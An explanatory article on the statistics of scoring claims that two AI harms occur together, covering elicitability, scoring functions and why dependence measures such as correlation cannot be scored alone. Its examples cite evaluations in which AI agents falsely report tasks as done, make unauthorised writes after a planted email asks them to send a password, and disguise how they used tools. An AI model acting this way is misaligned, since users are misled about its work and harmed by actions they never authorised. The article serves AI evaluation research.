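# Scoring Claims about How Strongly AI Harms Occur Together

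## What does it mean to say that two AI harms occur together, and to score that claim?

In the testing of AI systems, co-occurrence is the tendency of two kinds of harmful behaviour to occur in the same attempt at a task. Developers and outside evaluators mostly count each kind separately, such as how often a system misled its user or how often it took an unauthorised action. A co-occurrence figure also measures how much the two overlap. The combination can be worse than either harm alone, because a user who is misled about an unauthorised action has no reason to look for it, even though they could often have undone it. Scoring a co-occurrence figure means comparing it with how AI systems behave in later attempts that were not used to produce it. The theory for this comes from statistics, where meteorologists and economists have long needed to judge which of several forecasters did better.

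### A table of 10,000 runs

A run is one recorded attempt by an AI system at one task or prompt, which an evaluator checks for each harm. In this example, harm X is a false claim of success, where the system reports that it finished a task when it did not. Harm Y is an unauthorised write, where the system changes or sends something in an application that the user's task did not cover.

Both harms have close counterparts in a real test. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) ran AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating software) in a simulated world of nine apps and graded every run for seven kinds of failure, including "overclaim" and "boundary-write". In one task, the user wants a new password for the payment app Venmo, and a friend's email asks the agent to text the password over. An agent that sent the text, failed to change the password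 and reported the job done would commit both harms in one run.

The counts below are an invention, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Y occurs | Y does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X occurs** | 202 | 898 | 1,100 |
| **X does not occur** | 898 | 8,002 | 8,900 |
| **Total** | 1,100 | 8,900 | 10,000 |

The harm rate of X, which statisticians call its marginal probability, is the probability that X occurs in a run, whether or not Y does. Here X and Y each have a harm rate of 11% (1,100 out of 10,000 runs). The joint rate is the probability that both harms occur in the same run, which here is 2.02% (202 out of 10,000).

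Whether 2.02% is high depends on how common each harm is. Two events are independent if the probability of both equals the product of their separate probabilities, which here is 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.0121, or 1.21%. If the harms were independent, about 121 runs would be expected to contain both, but the table has 202, two thirds more. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) defines two events as positively dependent when their joint probability is at least the product of the separate ones, and negatively dependent when it is at most the product. The same comparison can be made with conditional probabilities. Of the 1,100 runs with a false claim of success, 18.4% also contain an unauthorised write, compared with 11% of all runs.

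A dependence measure summarizes this comparison in one number. The most familiar is the correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when the harms are independent. For this table it is about 0.08. There are many other measures, and Pohle and colleagues complain that practitioners have little theory to help them choose. All of them can be calculated from the two harm rates and the joint rate, because the rest of the table follows by subtraction (11% minus 2.02% leaves 8.98% of runs with X only). The harm rates alone do not determine the joint rate, which could be anywhere from 0% to 11% when both harm rates are 11%.

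### Runs, prompts and models

Each run is one data point, or unit of observation, in the table. An evaluator could instead use the prompt or the model as the unit, and the choice can change the answer completely.

Suppose that half of the 10,000 runs come from hard prompts and half from easy ones. Each harm has a rate of 20% on every hard prompt and 2% on every easy prompt, and the two harms are independent on any given prompt. Both harms then occur in 200 of the 5,000 hard runs (5,000 × 0.2 × 0.2) and 2 of the 5,000 easy runs, for a total of 202. Only X occurs in 800 hard runs and 98 easy runs, for a total of 898. These counts match the table above.

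The correlation between X and Y depends on how an evaluator measures it. Comparing the two harm rates from prompt to prompt gives a correlation of 1, because any prompt that is bad for one harm is equally bad for the other. Pooling all the runs gives 0.08, and looking only at repeated runs of a single prompt gives 0. All three figures are correct, but they have different uses. The first would help someone choose prompts for a test suite. The other two would help an engineer decide whether a false claim of success is evidence of an unauthorised write. The pooled figure applies if the engineer doesn't know how hard the prompt is, and the single-prompt figure applies if they do.

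The sign of the correlation can reverse when the comparison is between models. Lia and Dipta list how often each failure occurred in 16 models when all the hazards, including the friend's email, were planted in the same task. The correlation between overclaim and boundary-write, calculated from those rates, is about −0.41. For example, Qwen3.5 122B-A10B overclaimed in 82.7% of runs and made boundary-writes in 5.8%, while for Claude Fable 5.1 the rates were 35.9% and 33.0%. A plausible reason is that less capable models leave more tasks unfinished and so have more occasions to overclaim, while more capable models, as Lia and Dipta found, come across more of the planted requests. With only 16 models, the figure is also compatible with no correlation. Even a precise figure would not show whether a run with one failure is more likely to have the other. Inferring that from a correlation between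 models would be an ecological fallacy, the error of assuming that a correlation between groups also holds for the individuals within them.

Evidence on ordinary task failure, rather than pairs of harms, suggests that these gaps are common. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) is a reliability test of 18 language models on 136 families of four similar prompts. Within a single model, failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. Among the top 12 models, the rate of reliably solving a whole family was 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points higher than it would be if failures were independent. Across models, failures were concentrated on the same prompts. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, which had 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three prompts had 11 failures combined.

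Pooling runs from different tasks can also make a predictor look better than it is. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) examines programs that predict whether a coding agent's run will fail. These programs are usually scored by the chance that they rank a failed run as riskier than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. A measure of task difficulty scored 0.92 while using no information about the run itself. When only runs on the same task were compared, the programs scored 0.60 to 0.61, and knowing which model had made the attempt scored 0.72. Part or all of a co-occurrence figure from pooled runs may likewise come from the mix of prompts and models.

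### Descriptions and testable claims

"Both harms occurred in 202 of these 10,000 runs" describes a sample. It is true if the evaluator counted correctly, whatever happens in later runs. "Both harms will occur in 2.02% of runs" is a prediction about future runs, and it could turn out to be wrong. It is often unclear whether a published figure describes a sample or predicts future runs.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes this distinction for accuracy scores in *New Report*, which introduces the institute's 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the test questions are themselves a sample. Two models may therefore differ significantly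 on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

The same holds for the joint rate. If the 10,000 runs were independent draws, its standard error would be about 0.14 percentage points, and chance could hardly explain the gap between 2.02% and 1.21%. But runs on the same task are not independent, so Lia and Dipta calculated the margins of error on their averages by resampling whole groups of runs that share a task. A claim about new runs also has to specify whether those runs are new attempts at the old prompts, responses to new prompts, or real users' traffic.

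Only the claim about new runs needs a score, for example when a developer makes a forecast before a release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations that users had held with an earlier OpenAI model, had the newer GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared. They used these rates as forecasts, which they fixed after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes in real traffic. For misrepresenting the completion of work, which is close to harm X, they forecast 281.2 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 259.1. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, they forecast 1.7 and found 35.2. The median error across all the releases studied was smaller, a factor of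 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Each of these forecasts concerned one harm, but a developer could also forecast the share of replies in which two harms will coincide, and count again after release.

Or suppose two evaluators disagree about how often two harms occur together. Both accept that each harm has a rate of 11%, but one thinks the harms are independent and expects a joint rate of 1.21%, while the other has seen the table and expects 2.02%. They should be able to settle this with new runs if they agree beforehand on how to score their predictions.

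The hardest case to score is a predictor that issues a different figure for each context. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has an example for single failures. Its forecasters output a separate probability for every combination of model, training dataset and failure mode, and each probability is checked against a single outcome, whether or not the failure emerged. With one fixed figure and thousands of new runs, an auditor can recompute the figure from those runs and measure the difference. A single yes-or-no outcome is not enough to compute a rate, let alone a correlation, so the auditor must instead give each forecast a penalty and average the penalties.

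### Scores as average penalties

A scoring function computes a penalty from a reported value and an observed outcome. In the notation of *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009), a forecaster reports the values x₁ to xₙ, the outcomes are y₁ to yₙ, and the overall score is the average of the penalties S(xᵢ, yᵢ), so a lower score is better. A common penalty is the squared error, (x − y)². For yes-or-no outcomes, the average squared error is the Brier score, which *Alignment Forecasting* uses.

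The two reported joint rates can be scored on new runs, where a run's outcome is 1 if both harms occur and 0 otherwise. If 10,000 new runs happen to repeat the counts in the table, the evaluator who reported 1.21% incurs a penalty of (1 − 0.0121)², or about 0.976, on each of the 202 runs with both harms, and a penalty of 0.0121², or about 0.00015, on each of the other 9,798. The average is 0.01986. The same calculation gives 0.01979 for the evaluator who reported 2.02%, which is slightly better. The difference is small because nearly all of each average penalty comes from the unpredictability of individual runs, which no report could remove. A score therefore means little until it is compared with another evaluator's score on the same runs.

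Williams and colleagues made such a comparison between a simulation and rival forecasts, using a logarithmic penalty. One rival was the naive forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. For misrepresenting work, the naive forecast did better than the simulation. It was 256.0 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 259.1. For lying about tools, the naive forecast did far worse. It was 65.0 per 100,000, compared with 198.2 from the simulation and an actual rate of 206.8. Averaged over all 20 categories, the simulation did not beat the naive forecast.

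The choice of penalty matters because some penalties favor false reports. One example is the absolute error, which is the distance between report and outcome. Under this penalty, a third evaluator who reports that the two harms never coincide gets an average penalty of 0.0202 on the same 10,000 runs, while the evaluator who reported the correct 2.02% gets 0.0396. The false report scores better because the outcome is 0 on almost every run. A usable score must have its lowest expected penalty at the true value of the quantity in question. For a rate, the squared error and the logarithmic penalty both meet that condition.

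It is less clear how to score a dependence figure. A joint rate can be compared with the 0 or 1 from each run, but a single run has no correlation, only a record of whether X occurred and whether Y occurred. That alone does not rule out a score, since a single run has no average either, and squared error works well for averages. The harm rates are the more serious concern. One evaluator may be right about the dependence but wrong about the rates, perhaps because real users bring harder prompts than the test did, while another may be right about the rates but wrong about the dependence. To judge the dependence figure as a separate claim, a score should rank the first evaluator higher using only the reported figures and the observed runs.

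Can a single scoring function rank dependence figures in this way without the harm rates? Statisticians call a summary elicitable if some scoring function has its lowest expected penalty only at the summary's true value. The question is therefore which measures of co-occurrence are elicitable.

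## When can a single number be ranked by a single score?

Gneiting used a simulation to show how badly a ranking can go wrong when the penalty does not suit the forecast. Three invented forecasters predict the value of a volatile asset one day ahead. The value on day t is Z²ₜ, where Zₜ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²ₜ. The variance changes daily according to the formula

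σ²ₜ = 0.20 Z²ₜ₋₁ + 0.75 σ²ₜ₋₁ + 0.05,

so large values tend to come in clusters. In the long run the asset's average value is 1.

The statistician knows the formula and the current variance, and reports the true expected value, σ²ₜ. The optimist reports 5 every day, and the pessimist reports 0.05 every day. The absolute percentage error divides the absolute error by the outcome, and the relative error divides it by the reported value. These are the three forecasters' average penalties over 100,000 forecasts.

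| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| "Mr. Bayes" | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician has the lowest squared error of the three, but the pessimist wins on absolute error and absolute percentage error, and the optimist wins on relative error. A fourth forecaster, Mr. Bayes, knows everything the statistician knows and also which penalty will apply. He changes his report to suit the penalty, and none of the other three ever beats him.

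Mr. Bayes's reports explain the odd results. A few very large values pull the asset's mean far above its typical value, so the outcome falls below the statistician's forecast on about 68% of days. Under absolute error, the best report is the median, the value the outcome is equally likely to land above or below, which here is only 0.455 times σ²ₜ. Under relative error, the penalty for an overestimate is at most 1, while the penalty for an underestimate has no limit, so Mr. Bayes reports 2.366 times σ²ₜ. Under absolute percentage error, he reports practically zero, because the outcome is often tiny and dividing by it turns a modest overestimate into an enormous percentage, whereas a report near zero is off by about 100% each day. Absolute percentage error is popular in business. In three surveys from 1995 to 2007 that Gneiting cites, 44% to 52% of respondents used it.

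The problem is asking for "a forecast" and then choosing a penalty separately, not any of these penalties in itself. Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the penalty beforehand or asking for a particular summary, such as the mean, and using a penalty under which that summary is the best report.

### The definition

A functional T is a rule that turns a probability distribution F into a summary T(F), such as its mean. E_F[S(x, Y)] stands for the expected penalty for reporting x when the outcome Y has distribution F. A scoring function S is consistent for T if

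E_F[S(T(F), Y)] ≤ E_F[S(x, Y)]

for every report x and every distribution F in some class of distributions under consideration. It is strictly consistent if the two sides are equal only when x = T(F). Strictness matters because a penalty of 1 for every report would be consistent for every functional, and useless. T is elicitable, relative to that class, if a strictly consistent scoring function for it exists. The inequality has to hold across the whole class because whoever chooses the score does not know the true distribution.

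Squared error passes for the mean. If Y has mean μ, then

E[(x − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (x − μ)².

The variance term is the same for every report, and the other term is zero only when x = μ. (The variance has to be finite.)

Under absolute error, raising the report slightly increases the penalty when the outcome is below the report and reduces it by the same amount when the outcome is above. Raising the report therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the outcome is more likely to be above than below, which stops being true at the median. This is also why the false report of zero scored better than the true joint rate of 2.02%, since the median of those zeros and ones is 0.

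Ratios of expectations are elicitable too, provided the quantity in the denominator is always positive. Suppose an evaluator wants the number of unauthorised writes per hour of operation, meaning the expected number of writes in a run divided by the run's expected length. If a run lasts h hours and contains w writes, the penalty

S(x; h, w) = h(x − w/h)²

is strictly consistent for that ratio. It is a squared error that counts long runs more heavily. Without the weight h, the best report would be the average of the separate hourly rates, which is a different number. For a one-hour run and a three-hour run with two writes each, the ratio is 4/4 = 1 per hour, while the separate rates average 1.33. Gneiting proved the result for ratios based on a single observed quantity, and Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, gives a version that covers outcomes with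 several parts, like this one.

### The mixture test

Finding one score that works is enough to show that a functional is elicitable. Showing that no score works seems harder, because there are infinitely many candidates. Kent Osband found a shortcut in his 1985 doctoral thesis.

It uses mixtures. The pooled runs from hard and easy prompts in the earlier example follow a mixture of two distributions. In general, a mixture of F₀ and F₁ has the form F_λ = (1 − λ)F₀ + λF₁, where λ is the share of outcomes that come from F₁. Expected penalties mix in the same proportions:

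E_{F_λ}[S(x, Y)] = (1 − λ) E_{F₀}[S(x, Y)] + λ E_{F₁}[S(x, Y)].

Suppose S is strictly consistent for T, and T has the same value t under F₀ and F₁. Then reporting t gives a lower expected penalty than any other report under both F₀ and F₁. The expected penalty under the mixture F_λ is a weighted average of those two, so t is also the unique best report under F_λ. Since S is strictly consistent, T(F_λ) = t.

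A level set of T is the set of all distributions that share a value of T, and a set is convex if every mixture of two members is also a member. Osband's result is that every elicitable functional has convex level sets. A functional is therefore not elicitable if even one mixture of two distributions with the same value of T has a different value.

The variance fails this test. Suppose we record each run of an AI system as 1 if the system falsely claims success and 0 otherwise. A system that never does this and one that always does both have a variance of 0, because their outcomes never change. Pooling equal numbers of runs from the two systems gives half zeros and half ones, which have a variance of 0.25.

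No score can be strictly consistent for the variance. Such a score would have to satisfy S(0, 0) < S(0.25, 0), because the system that always produces a 0 has a true variance of 0. It would also have to satisfy S(0, 1) < S(0.25, 1), because the system that always produces a 1 has the same variance. Averaging the two inequalities shows that, on the pooled runs, the false report of 0 has a lower expected penalty than the true value of 0.25, which contradicts strict consistency. The score uses only one outcome at a time, and a single 0 or 1 doesn't show whether other runs would have come out differently.

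Brehmer works out the general case. If two distributions have the same variance and means μ₀ and μ₁, the variance of their mixture is larger by

λ(1 − λ)(μ₀ − μ₁)².

The excess disappears when the means are equal, and this leaves a way out. If every distribution under consideration has a mean of 0, the variance is simply the mean of Y², which is elicitable. The same holds for any other known mean μ, with the penalty (v − (y − μ)²)² for a reported variance v. Elicitability is always relative to a class of distributions, and a functional that fails on a broad class may pass on a narrower one. (For dependence measures, it will matter in the same way whether the harm rates are known.)

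Combining elicitable quantities can also produce one that is not elicitable. Every quantile (a value below which a given share of outcomes falls) is elicitable, but Gneiting notes that the sum of two different quantiles generally is not. Squaring a mean can also remove elicitability. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2018) gives an example with outcomes −1, 0 and 1. The squared mean is 1 whether the outcome is always −1 or always 1, but an even mixture of the two has a mean of 0, so its squared mean is 0.

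### When the test is sufficient

For a functional that produces a single number, passing the mixture test proves, under fairly mild conditions, that a score exists, though it does not prove this in general. Nicolas Lambert showed this for outcomes with finitely many possible values, assuming that the functional is continuous (a small change in the distribution changes its value only a little) and is not constant on any open set of distributions. A run checked for two harms meets the finiteness requirement because it has only four possible outcomes (both harms, only X, only Y or neither).

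In *Elicitation and Identification of Properties*, Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014) proved a similar theorem for outcomes on a continuous scale, for distributions with bounded densities. Lambert had published a version of it two years earlier, but they found a serious error in his proof and had to use a different, longer one.

The idea behind both results is geometric. With finitely many outcomes, a distribution is a list of probabilities and can be drawn as a point. For two harms, all the possible points form a solid tetrahedron. Under the conditions of the theorem, the distributions with T = t form a flat slice through the solid, with lower values of T on one side and higher values on the other. A flat slice has a linear equation, which can be written as

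E_F[V(t, Y)] = 0.

V is called an identification function, and for the mean it is V(t, y) = t − y. Its expected value is negative when t is too low, zero when t is right and positive when t is too high. Integrating V with respect to t therefore gives a score whose expected penalty falls until t reaches the true value and rises afterwards. For the mean, this score is (t − y)²/2, which is half the squared error.

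Without these conditions, convex level sets may not be enough. The mode, or most likely value, has convex level sets, but it is not continuous in the required sense, since a tiny bump in a density can move its highest point a long way. Gneiting left open whether the mode was elicitable, and in 2014 Claudio Heinrich proved that it is not for distributions with a smooth density and a single peak. *Vector-Valued Property Elicitation* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) gives a counterexample showing that convex level sets are also not sufficient in general for functionals made up of several numbers.

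### Asking for two numbers

The variance becomes elicitable if the forecaster reports the mean along with it. To see why, start with the mean of Y and the mean of Y². Each is an expectation, so each can be scored with squared error, and the sum of the two penalties is strictly consistent for the pair. The variance equals the mean of Y² minus the square of the mean of Y. Anyone who reports a mean m and a variance v has therefore also reported v + m² as the mean of Y². Substituting this gives a score for the mean and variance together:

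S(m, v; y) = (m − y)² + (v + m² − y²)².

The step from one pair to the other is an example of Osband's revelation principle, under which any one-to-one transformation of an elicitable functional is elicitable. The principle also applies to single numbers. For instance, a forecaster can report the odds of a harm instead of its probability, because the auditor can convert the odds back to a probability before calculating the penalty.

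Statisticians call the mean and variance jointly elicitable. The case that attracted most attention is expected shortfall in finance, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. Expected shortfall is not elicitable alone, but Brehmer reports that Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved it is elicitable together with value at risk, the loss at which those worst cases begin.

In a joint score, the penalty for a reported variance depends on the reported mean. Suppose the length of a run has a mean of 10 minutes and a variance of 4, so that the mean of its square is 104. One forecaster reports a mean of 9 and the correct variance of 4. Their expected penalty exceeds the minimum by 1² + (4 + 81 − 104)² = 362. Another reports the correct mean and a variance of 10, which is two and a half times the true value, and exceeds the minimum by only (10 + 100 − 104)² = 36. Given a reported mean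 of 9, the first forecaster would have had the lowest expected penalty by reporting a variance of 23. Strict consistency guarantees only that the expected penalty is lowest when both numbers are correct. If one is wrong, reporting the other correctly can increase the penalty.

Frongillo and Kash (2018) treat elicitability as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. They define the elicitation complexity of a summary as the smallest number of jointly elicitable values a forecaster must report for an auditor to compute it. The squared mean is not elicitable, but it has a complexity of 1 because the forecaster can report the mean and the auditor can square it. The variance has a complexity of 2. These figures require some restriction on what the forecaster may report. Without one, every summary would have a complexity of 1, because the digits of a single real number can encode an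 entire distribution. For the variance, Frongillo and Kash require the reported values to have an identification function.

A forecaster can always report the whole distribution, and an auditor can judge that report with a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives the lowest expected penalty only to the true distribution. When a run is checked for two harms, the two harm rates and the joint rate determine the whole distribution, so an auditor never needs more than three reported numbers to score a summary of it.

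### Reports that are all wrong

In practice, every evaluator's estimate is at least slightly off. Strict consistency guarantees that the true value has a better expected score than any other report. Fissler and Ziegel (2018) point out in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* that this property does not by itself determine which of two wrong reports should score better.

For a single number, under weak conditions, if two reports err in the same direction, the one closer to the truth has a lower or equal expected penalty. The mode is again an exception. Suppose that 50% of runs contain no harm, 10% contain one and 40% contain two, and that the penalty is 0 for naming the exact number and 1 otherwise. The best report is 0, the mode. A report of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.9 and a report of 2 has only 0.6, although 1 is closer to 0. For several numbers at once, it is not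 obvious what "closer" should mean. Fissler and Ziegel consider overall distance, closeness in every component and position along a straight line from the truth.

Two reports on opposite sides of the true rate are harder to rank because the order can depend on the score. Suppose the true joint rate is 2%, one evaluator reports 1% and another reports 3.2%. Under squared error the report of 1% is better, since it is off by 1 percentage point rather than 1.2. Under the logarithmic penalty the report of 3.2% is better. Its expected penalty exceeds the minimum by 0.0027 at 1.6 times the true rate, while the report of 1%, at half the true rate, exceeds it by 0.0039.

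Besides these two, infinitely many other scores are strictly consistent for a rate. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that, under some smoothness conditions, the consistent scores for a mean are those of the form

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where φ is a convex function, one whose graph never bends downwards. The penalty is the gap, measured at the outcome, between the graph of φ and its tangent at the report. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error, and φ(x) = x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x) gives the logarithmic penalty for a yes-or-no outcome.

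Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, finds that all these scores agree on a ranking when the forecasters' models are correct and free of estimation error and their information is nested, meaning that one of any two forecasters knows everything the other knows. Otherwise the ranking generally depends on which score is used. Evaluators of AI systems will seldom meet these conditions, because each estimates rates from a limited number of runs, often on prompts that the others have not seen. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with infinite data.

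Sometimes one forecast has the lower expected penalty under every consistent score, so the choice of score does not affect the ranking. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) calls this dominance. For some unusual functionals, there is almost no choice of score. Navas (2026), in *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry*, studies outcomes that are sets of shares adding up to 1, and a kind of average defined as the point with the smallest mean squared distance from the outcomes. With one standard measure of distance and at least three categories, only one sufficiently smooth score is consistent for this average, apart from changes that do not affect the ranking.

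An ordinary rate has no such unique score. If the loss from a wrong forecast is known, Fissler and Ziegel recommend using that loss as the score. Otherwise, they recommend choosing the score before anyone inspects the data and telling the forecasters in advance, because someone who chooses it after seeing the data may be able to choose which forecaster wins.

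## Which co-occurrence figures can be scored alone?

The table below lists twelve common figures that describe the overlap between two harms with a single number. Five are elicitable, meaning they can be scored alone, and the other seven, including the correlation and the odds ratio, are not. This classification follows from published theorems by short calculations, although no published source appears to set it out for yes-or-no harms.

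The values come from the same 10,000 runs as before, where X is a false claim of success and Y is an unauthorised write. Each harm occurs in 2% of the 5,000 easy runs, which represent routine requests, and in 20% of the 5,000 hard runs, which represent requests that put the system under pressure, for example with a deadline it cannot meet. Within each group the harms are still independent. In the formulas, p and q are the harm rates of X and Y, and j is the joint rate.

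| Figure | Formula | Routine runs | Pressured runs | All runs | Scorable alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rate | j | 0.04% | 4% | 2.02% | Yes |
| Probability of at least one harm | p + q − j | 3.96% | 36% | 19.98% | Yes |
| Expected number of harms | p + q | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.22 | Yes |
| Rate of Y given X | j / p | 2% | 20% | 18.4% | Yes |
| Jaccard index | j / (p + q − j) | 0.010 | 0.111 | 0.101 | Yes |
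| Covariance | j − pq | 0 | 0 | 0.0081 | No |
| Phi | (j − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)) | 0 | 0 | 0.083 | No |
| Odds ratio (OR) | j(1 − p − q + j) / ((p − j)(q − j)) | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | No |
| Yule's Q | (OR − 1) / (OR + 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | No |
| Lift | j / (pq) | 1 | 1 | 1.67 | No |
| Cohen's kappa | 2(j − pq) / (p + q − 2pq) | 0 | 0 | 0.083 | No |
| Mutual information | sum of P log₂(P / P*) over the four outcomes | 0 | 0 | 0.0043 bits | No |

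Phi is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. The odds ratio compares the odds of an unauthorised write in runs with a false claim (202 to 898) with the odds in the other runs (898 to 8,002), and Yule's Q rescales it to run from −1 to 1. Lift is how often the harms coincide divided by how often they would if they were independent. Cohen's kappa was developed to measure how far two people labelling the same items agree beyond chance, and it equals phi here only because the two harms have the same rate. Mutual information is how much, on average, you learn about one harm by finding out whether the other occurred. In its formula, P is the probability of an outcome and P* is what that probability would be if the harms were independent.

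### Scores for the five figures that pass

Let X and Y also stand for the results of a single run, each equal to 1 if its harm occurs and 0 if it does not. The squared error for a reported joint rate r is (r − XY)², because XY is 1 only when both harms occur. For a reported expected number of harms it is (r − X − Y)², and for a reported probability of at least one harm it is (r − U)², where U is 1 if either harm occurs. Each figure is the average of a quantity an auditor can observe in a single run, and Brehmer notes that such averages are elicitable. But the expected number of harms describes overlap poorly, because it is 0.22 whether the two harms always coincide or never do.

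The rate of Y given X, which statisticians write as P(Y|X), is the share of runs with a false claim that also contain an unauthorised write. An auditor can score it by ignoring every run without a false claim and applying squared error to the rest:

S(r; X, Y) = X(r − Y)².

If the true conditional rate is c, the expected penalty is

E[X(r − Y)²] = p(r − c)² + pc(1 − c).

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero only when r = c, provided that harm X sometimes occurs. Of the two evaluators who agree on the harm rates but disagree about the overlap, the one who believes the harms are independent would report a conditional rate of 11%, and the one who has seen the table would report 18.4%. On 10,000 new runs that repeat the table, their average penalties are 0.0171 and 0.0165. Both penalties come entirely from the 1,100 runs with a false claim.

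Penalties of this form are much older than the word "elicitable". The mathematician Bruno de Finetti judged probability forecasts by their squared errors, and *Quasi Conjunction, Quasi Disjunction, T-norms and T-conorms* (2013) gives the version for conditional events, in which the squared error counts only if the condition holds. According to *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014), de Finetti also recognised that squared penalties give people a reason to state their real probabilities.

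P(Y|X) is the expected value of XY divided by the expected value of X. The modern theorems on such ratios do not quite cover it, because both Gneiting and Brehmer assume that the quantity in the denominator is positive for every outcome, and X is 0 in most runs. Another of Gneiting's theorems applies here. If an auditor multiplies a strictly consistent score by a weight that depends only on the outcome and may be zero for some outcomes, the result is strictly consistent for the same summary of a reweighted distribution. With X as the weight, only the runs with a false claim remain, and the mean of Y among them is P(Y|X).

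The Jaccard index is the share of runs with at least one harm that contain both. Since this is also a conditional probability, the same construction works with U as the weight:

S(r; X, Y) = U(r − XY)².

If the harms were independent with rates of 11%, the index would be 0.058 instead of 0.101.

Both ratios pass the mixture test because pooling two groups of runs averages their values. Of the 1,100 runs with a false claim, 100 are routine and 1,000 are pressured, so the pooled conditional rate is

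(100 × 2% + 1,000 × 20%) / 1,100 = 18.4%.

If the conditional rate had been the same in both groups, the pooled runs would have had that rate too, no matter how many runs came from each group.

### Why the dependence measures fail

The odds ratio does not average in this way. The routine runs include 2 with both harms, 98 with only X, 98 with only Y and 4,802 with neither, which gives an odds ratio of (2 × 4,802) / (98 × 98) = 1. For the pressured runs it is (200 × 3,200) / (800 × 800), which is also 1. For all the runs together it is (202 × 8,002) / (898 × 898), or about 2.00.

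The odds ratio therefore fails the mixture test, so no score can be strictly consistent for it. Phi fails in the same way because it is 0 in each group but 0.083 in the pool. The other five measures also fail this way.

The size of the jump follows a simple formula. Suppose the harms are independent in each of two groups, with rates p₀ and q₀ in one group and p₁ and q₁ in the other, and that a share λ of the runs comes from the group with rates p₁ and q₁. The covariance in the pooled runs is then

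λ(1 − λ)(p₁ − p₀)(q₁ − q₀).

Here the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0081. Brehmer's formula for the variance has the same form, because a variance is the covariance of a quantity with itself. The covariance is zero only if at least one of the harms has the same rate in both groups. The pooled harms are positively dependent if pressure raises both rates, and negatively dependent if it raises one and lowers the other.

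Suppose a measure has one value whenever the harms are independent and other values whenever they are not. It cannot be scored alone on any class of distributions that contains two under which the harms are independent and a mixture of those two under which they are not. The underlying fact is that the probability distributions that make two propositions irrelevant to each other do not form a convex set. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) reports that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey pointed this out in 1987.

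The rule also covers measures that are not in the table, such as the difference between the rate of Y with and without X. That difference is 18.4% − 10.1% = 8.3 percentage points for all the runs and zero within each group. It is not elicitable, although each of the two conditional rates is. Yule's Q, the odds ratio, Cole's coefficient and phi cannot be scored alone either. Pohle and colleagues call the first three "proper" and phi "improper", but their objection to phi concerns the range of values it can take, and their use of the word is unrelated to proper scoring rules.

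A better dependence measure would not help either, because any elicitable figure that has the same value whenever the harms are independent has that value for every table, and so cannot measure dependence. Imagine four systems: one commits both harms in every run, one commits only X, one commits only Y, and one commits neither. In each system the harms are technically independent, because both rates are 0% or 100% and the joint rate is their product. Yet runs from these four systems, pooled in the right proportions, can reproduce any two-by-two table. The table of 10,000 runs needs shares of 2.02%, 8.98%, 8.98% and 80.02%. An elicitable figure with the same value for all four systems must keep that value in every mixture of them, and so in every table. Phi and the odds ratio are undefined for such extreme systems, but rates just short of 0% and 100% lead to the same conclusion.

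Brehmer concedes that "not elicitable" is always shorthand for failure on a reasonably rich class of distributions, and that what counts as rich is a matter of judgement. For AI testing, it would be odd to exclude these mixtures from the class, because that would rule out any collection of prompts in which some make both harms more likely than others do. Test suites usually vary in difficulty from prompt to prompt, as in *Humanity's First Exam*.

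### Related results

The closest published result concerns harms measured on a continuous scale, such as the money lost and the minutes of downtime in a run. The copula of such quantities describes how they depend on each other, separately from how each is distributed on its own. *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?* (Fissler and Hoga, 2024) proves that copulas are not elicitable in general. The proof compares a distribution with a shifted copy of itself. Adding a fixed amount to every loss and every downtime leaves the copula unchanged, but mixing the original and shifted distributions can change it, much as pooling routine and pressured runs produces a correlation. The theorem does not apply directly to yes-or-no harms, because the copula is unique only when the separate distributions are continuous.

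Mutual information is most closely related to entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. Frongillo and Kash prove bounds on the elicitation complexity of entropy.

Calibration checks have the same problem. A forecaster is calibrated if each value they report is correct for all the cases in which they reported it, taken together. Suppose a forecaster knows whether each run is routine or pressured and correctly reports an odds ratio of 1 every time. An auditor who pools these runs will find an odds ratio of 2.00 and may conclude that the forecaster was wrong. More generally, Noarov and Roth (2023) prove in *The Scope of Multicalibration* that, under mild conditions, for any continuous summary that is not elicitable, there are simple cases in which even a perfect predictor fails the calibration check.

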